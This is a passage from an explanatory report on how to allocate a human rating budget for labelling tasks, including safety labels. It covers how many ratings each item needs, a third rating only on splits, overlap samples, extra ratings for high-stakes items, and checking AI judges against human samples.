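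The researchers also compared two ways of spending a budget when the goal was to predict the labels on the next remark. One spread the ratings as evenly as possible, and the other collected three ratings for some remarks and none for the rest. Even spreading did better at all five budgets in all three datasets, and the difference was significant in 14 of the 15 cases. This supports giving every item a first rating before giving any item a third. It doesn't show that one rating is enough, and emotion labels may behave differently from safety labels.

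| Study | Ratings | What it scored | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Real, from professionals | Ranking of systems by average score | One rating on more documents |
| Homan and colleagues | Simulated | Distance from the average human rating | Up to about 100 per item |
| Pandita and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated | Match with the most common answer | One or two per item on four of five datasets |
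| Pandita and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated | Match with the spread of answers | 40 to 240 per item |
| Pandita and colleagues, 2026 | Real, resampled by rater | Distance from the human distribution | 20 to 100 per item |
| Wen and colleagues | Real emotion labels | Prediction of later labels | Even spreading |

Most of the conflict comes from the third column. Errors on different items can cancel out in averages and rankings, but not in measures of distance from the human ratings, because noise on any item increases the distance.

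### Setting K for individual scores

Rating more items does not help when a project needs a trustworthy score for each one, such as when deciding which responses to publish as examples. In machine translation, one rating per segment is best for ranking translation systems, but a 2015 study cited by Riley and colleagues found that crowdworkers' scores for individual segments needed at least 15 ratings each.

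A pilot can determine the number. Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for the number of raters gives:

K = (R / (1 − R)) × ((1 − r) / r)

R is the reliability the project wants for the average rating, and r is the reliability of a single rating. For their study of AI drawings, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender set R at 0.75 and ran a pilot in which people rated 30 drawings. From the pilot, they estimated r at 0.33 for creativity, which meant they needed seven ratings per drawing. Because 30 drawings give an uncertain estimate, they used the lower end of its confidence range, 0.21, and collected 12 ratings per drawing.

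The caution was justified, because r was only 0.25 in the full study. Seven ratings per drawing would have given a reliability of 0.70, whereas 12 gave 0.80. The five extra ratings per drawing added 15,000 ratings on each question across the 3,000 drawings.

### A third rating only after a split

As with adjudication, a project that wants majority labels can save money by paying for a third rating only when the first two raters disagree. The labels are the same as if every item had three ratings, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

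Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of items. If a third person rates only those items, the project needs 2.32 ratings per item on average. A budget of 30,000 ratings then covers 12,931 items instead of 10,000, with the same 89.6% accuracy. Similarly, a project that uses a majority of five can stop rating an item as soon as three people agree, which takes 3.63 ratings per item on average instead of five.

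The saving is smaller on contested material, though even if raters disagree half the time, the average is only 2.5 ratings per item. The project has to send items out in two rounds, which takes longer. It also shouldn't tell the third rater that the first two disagreed, because the rater could infer that the item is borderline.

This scheme biases soft labels computed from all the votes. When 80% of the rater pool would call an item unsafe, the average share of "unsafe" votes is 83%, because rating stops whenever the first two votes agree. Using only the first two votes gives the right average. The same problem and fix apply to agreement statistics.

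Predicting which items need more ratings is harder. Wen and colleagues trained a simple model to estimate how much each further rating would help, using only information available before anyone rated the item. Allocating ratings by these estimates instead of evenly improved predictions at every budget on two datasets but made them worse on the third. Simpler rules, such as assigning more raters to items where a model is least confident, had no consistent benefit. A team should test such a rule on data it already has before relying on it.

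### Overlap on a sample

A project that mainly needs single ratings can still have some items rated twice. With 30,000 ratings, it could rate 29,000 items once and give a random 1,000 of them a second rating, which reduces the number of items by about 3%. If raters agree 73% of the time, the project can estimate that rate from the sample to within about three percentage points overall, and to within about nine points in each of ten equally common harm categories. It can then work out r and decide whether the next batch needs a larger K.

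It also matters which raters share documents. For the German translations, Riley and colleagues divided the documents into seven groups and rotated seven raters through them, so that raters A, B and C judged the first group, B, C and D the second, and so on. No document had more than three raters, but every rater shared documents with several others, so all seven could be compared, either directly or through other raters. For Chinese, two separate trios each judged half the documents. If one trio had given lower scores, nobody could have told whether it was stricter or had judged worse translations.

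### More ratings where mistakes cost more

A team may also give more ratings to items where a wrong label could do more harm. With 30,000 ratings, it could give seven ratings to each of 1,000 items about weapons or suicide and one rating to each of 23,000 others. The high-stakes items would then be about 4% of the total but receive 23% of the ratings. A plain average of all the ratings would count these items nearly six times too heavily, so the team should average the ratings within each item first.

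When to stop collecting votes can also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose 20% of the items in a category are harmful, and raters are right 80% of the time on both harmful and safe items. Each "safe" vote divides the odds that an item is harmful by four, so the probability falls from 20% to 5.9% after one vote, 1.5% after two and 0.4% after three. If a missed harm is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging is 9.1%, as before, and one "safe" vote clears the item. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and clearing the item takes three "safe" votes.

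This rule assumes that votes are independent evidence about a correct answer. When raters disagree about an item because their values differ, the money may be better spent on writing a clearer policy.

### Leaving easy items to AI judges

AI judges can rate the items that seem easy, which frees human ratings for the rest. Suppose a project has 20,000 items and a panel of AI judges agrees on 12,000 of them. Three people rate each of the other 8,000, and one person checks a random 600 of the agreed items. That takes 24,600 human ratings, instead of the 60,000 needed for three people to rate every item.

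The 600 checks are essential because even unanimous AI judges can be wrong. If the checks found an error rate close to the 9.1% for Kohli's unanimous panel, around 1,080 of the 12,000 labels would be wrong, with a plausible range of about 800 to 1,360. The team could then leave fewer items to the judges, for example by excluding the harm categories where the checks found most errors. A single human checker also makes mistakes, so a second person should look at the apparent errors.

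If the team needs only an overall rate, it can use the AI labels on every item and correct them with a random sample of human ratings:

corrected rate = AI rate on all items + average of (human label − AI label) on the sample

For instance, an AI judge might label 18% of 20,000 responses unsafe, while on a random 1,000 of them the human raters' unsafe rate is three percentage points higher than the judge's. The corrected rate is then 21%. Its precision depends on how often the judge and the human raters disagree on individual items. If they disagree on 5% of items, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, and matching that without the judge would take around 2,900 human ratings. If they disagree on 15%, the margin is about 2.5 points, almost the same as from the 1,000 human ratings alone.

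Disagreement among raters limits how much this method can save. If two raters agree on 73% of items and every item is equally contested, even a judge that always gave the more common answer would differ from a single rater 16% of the time.
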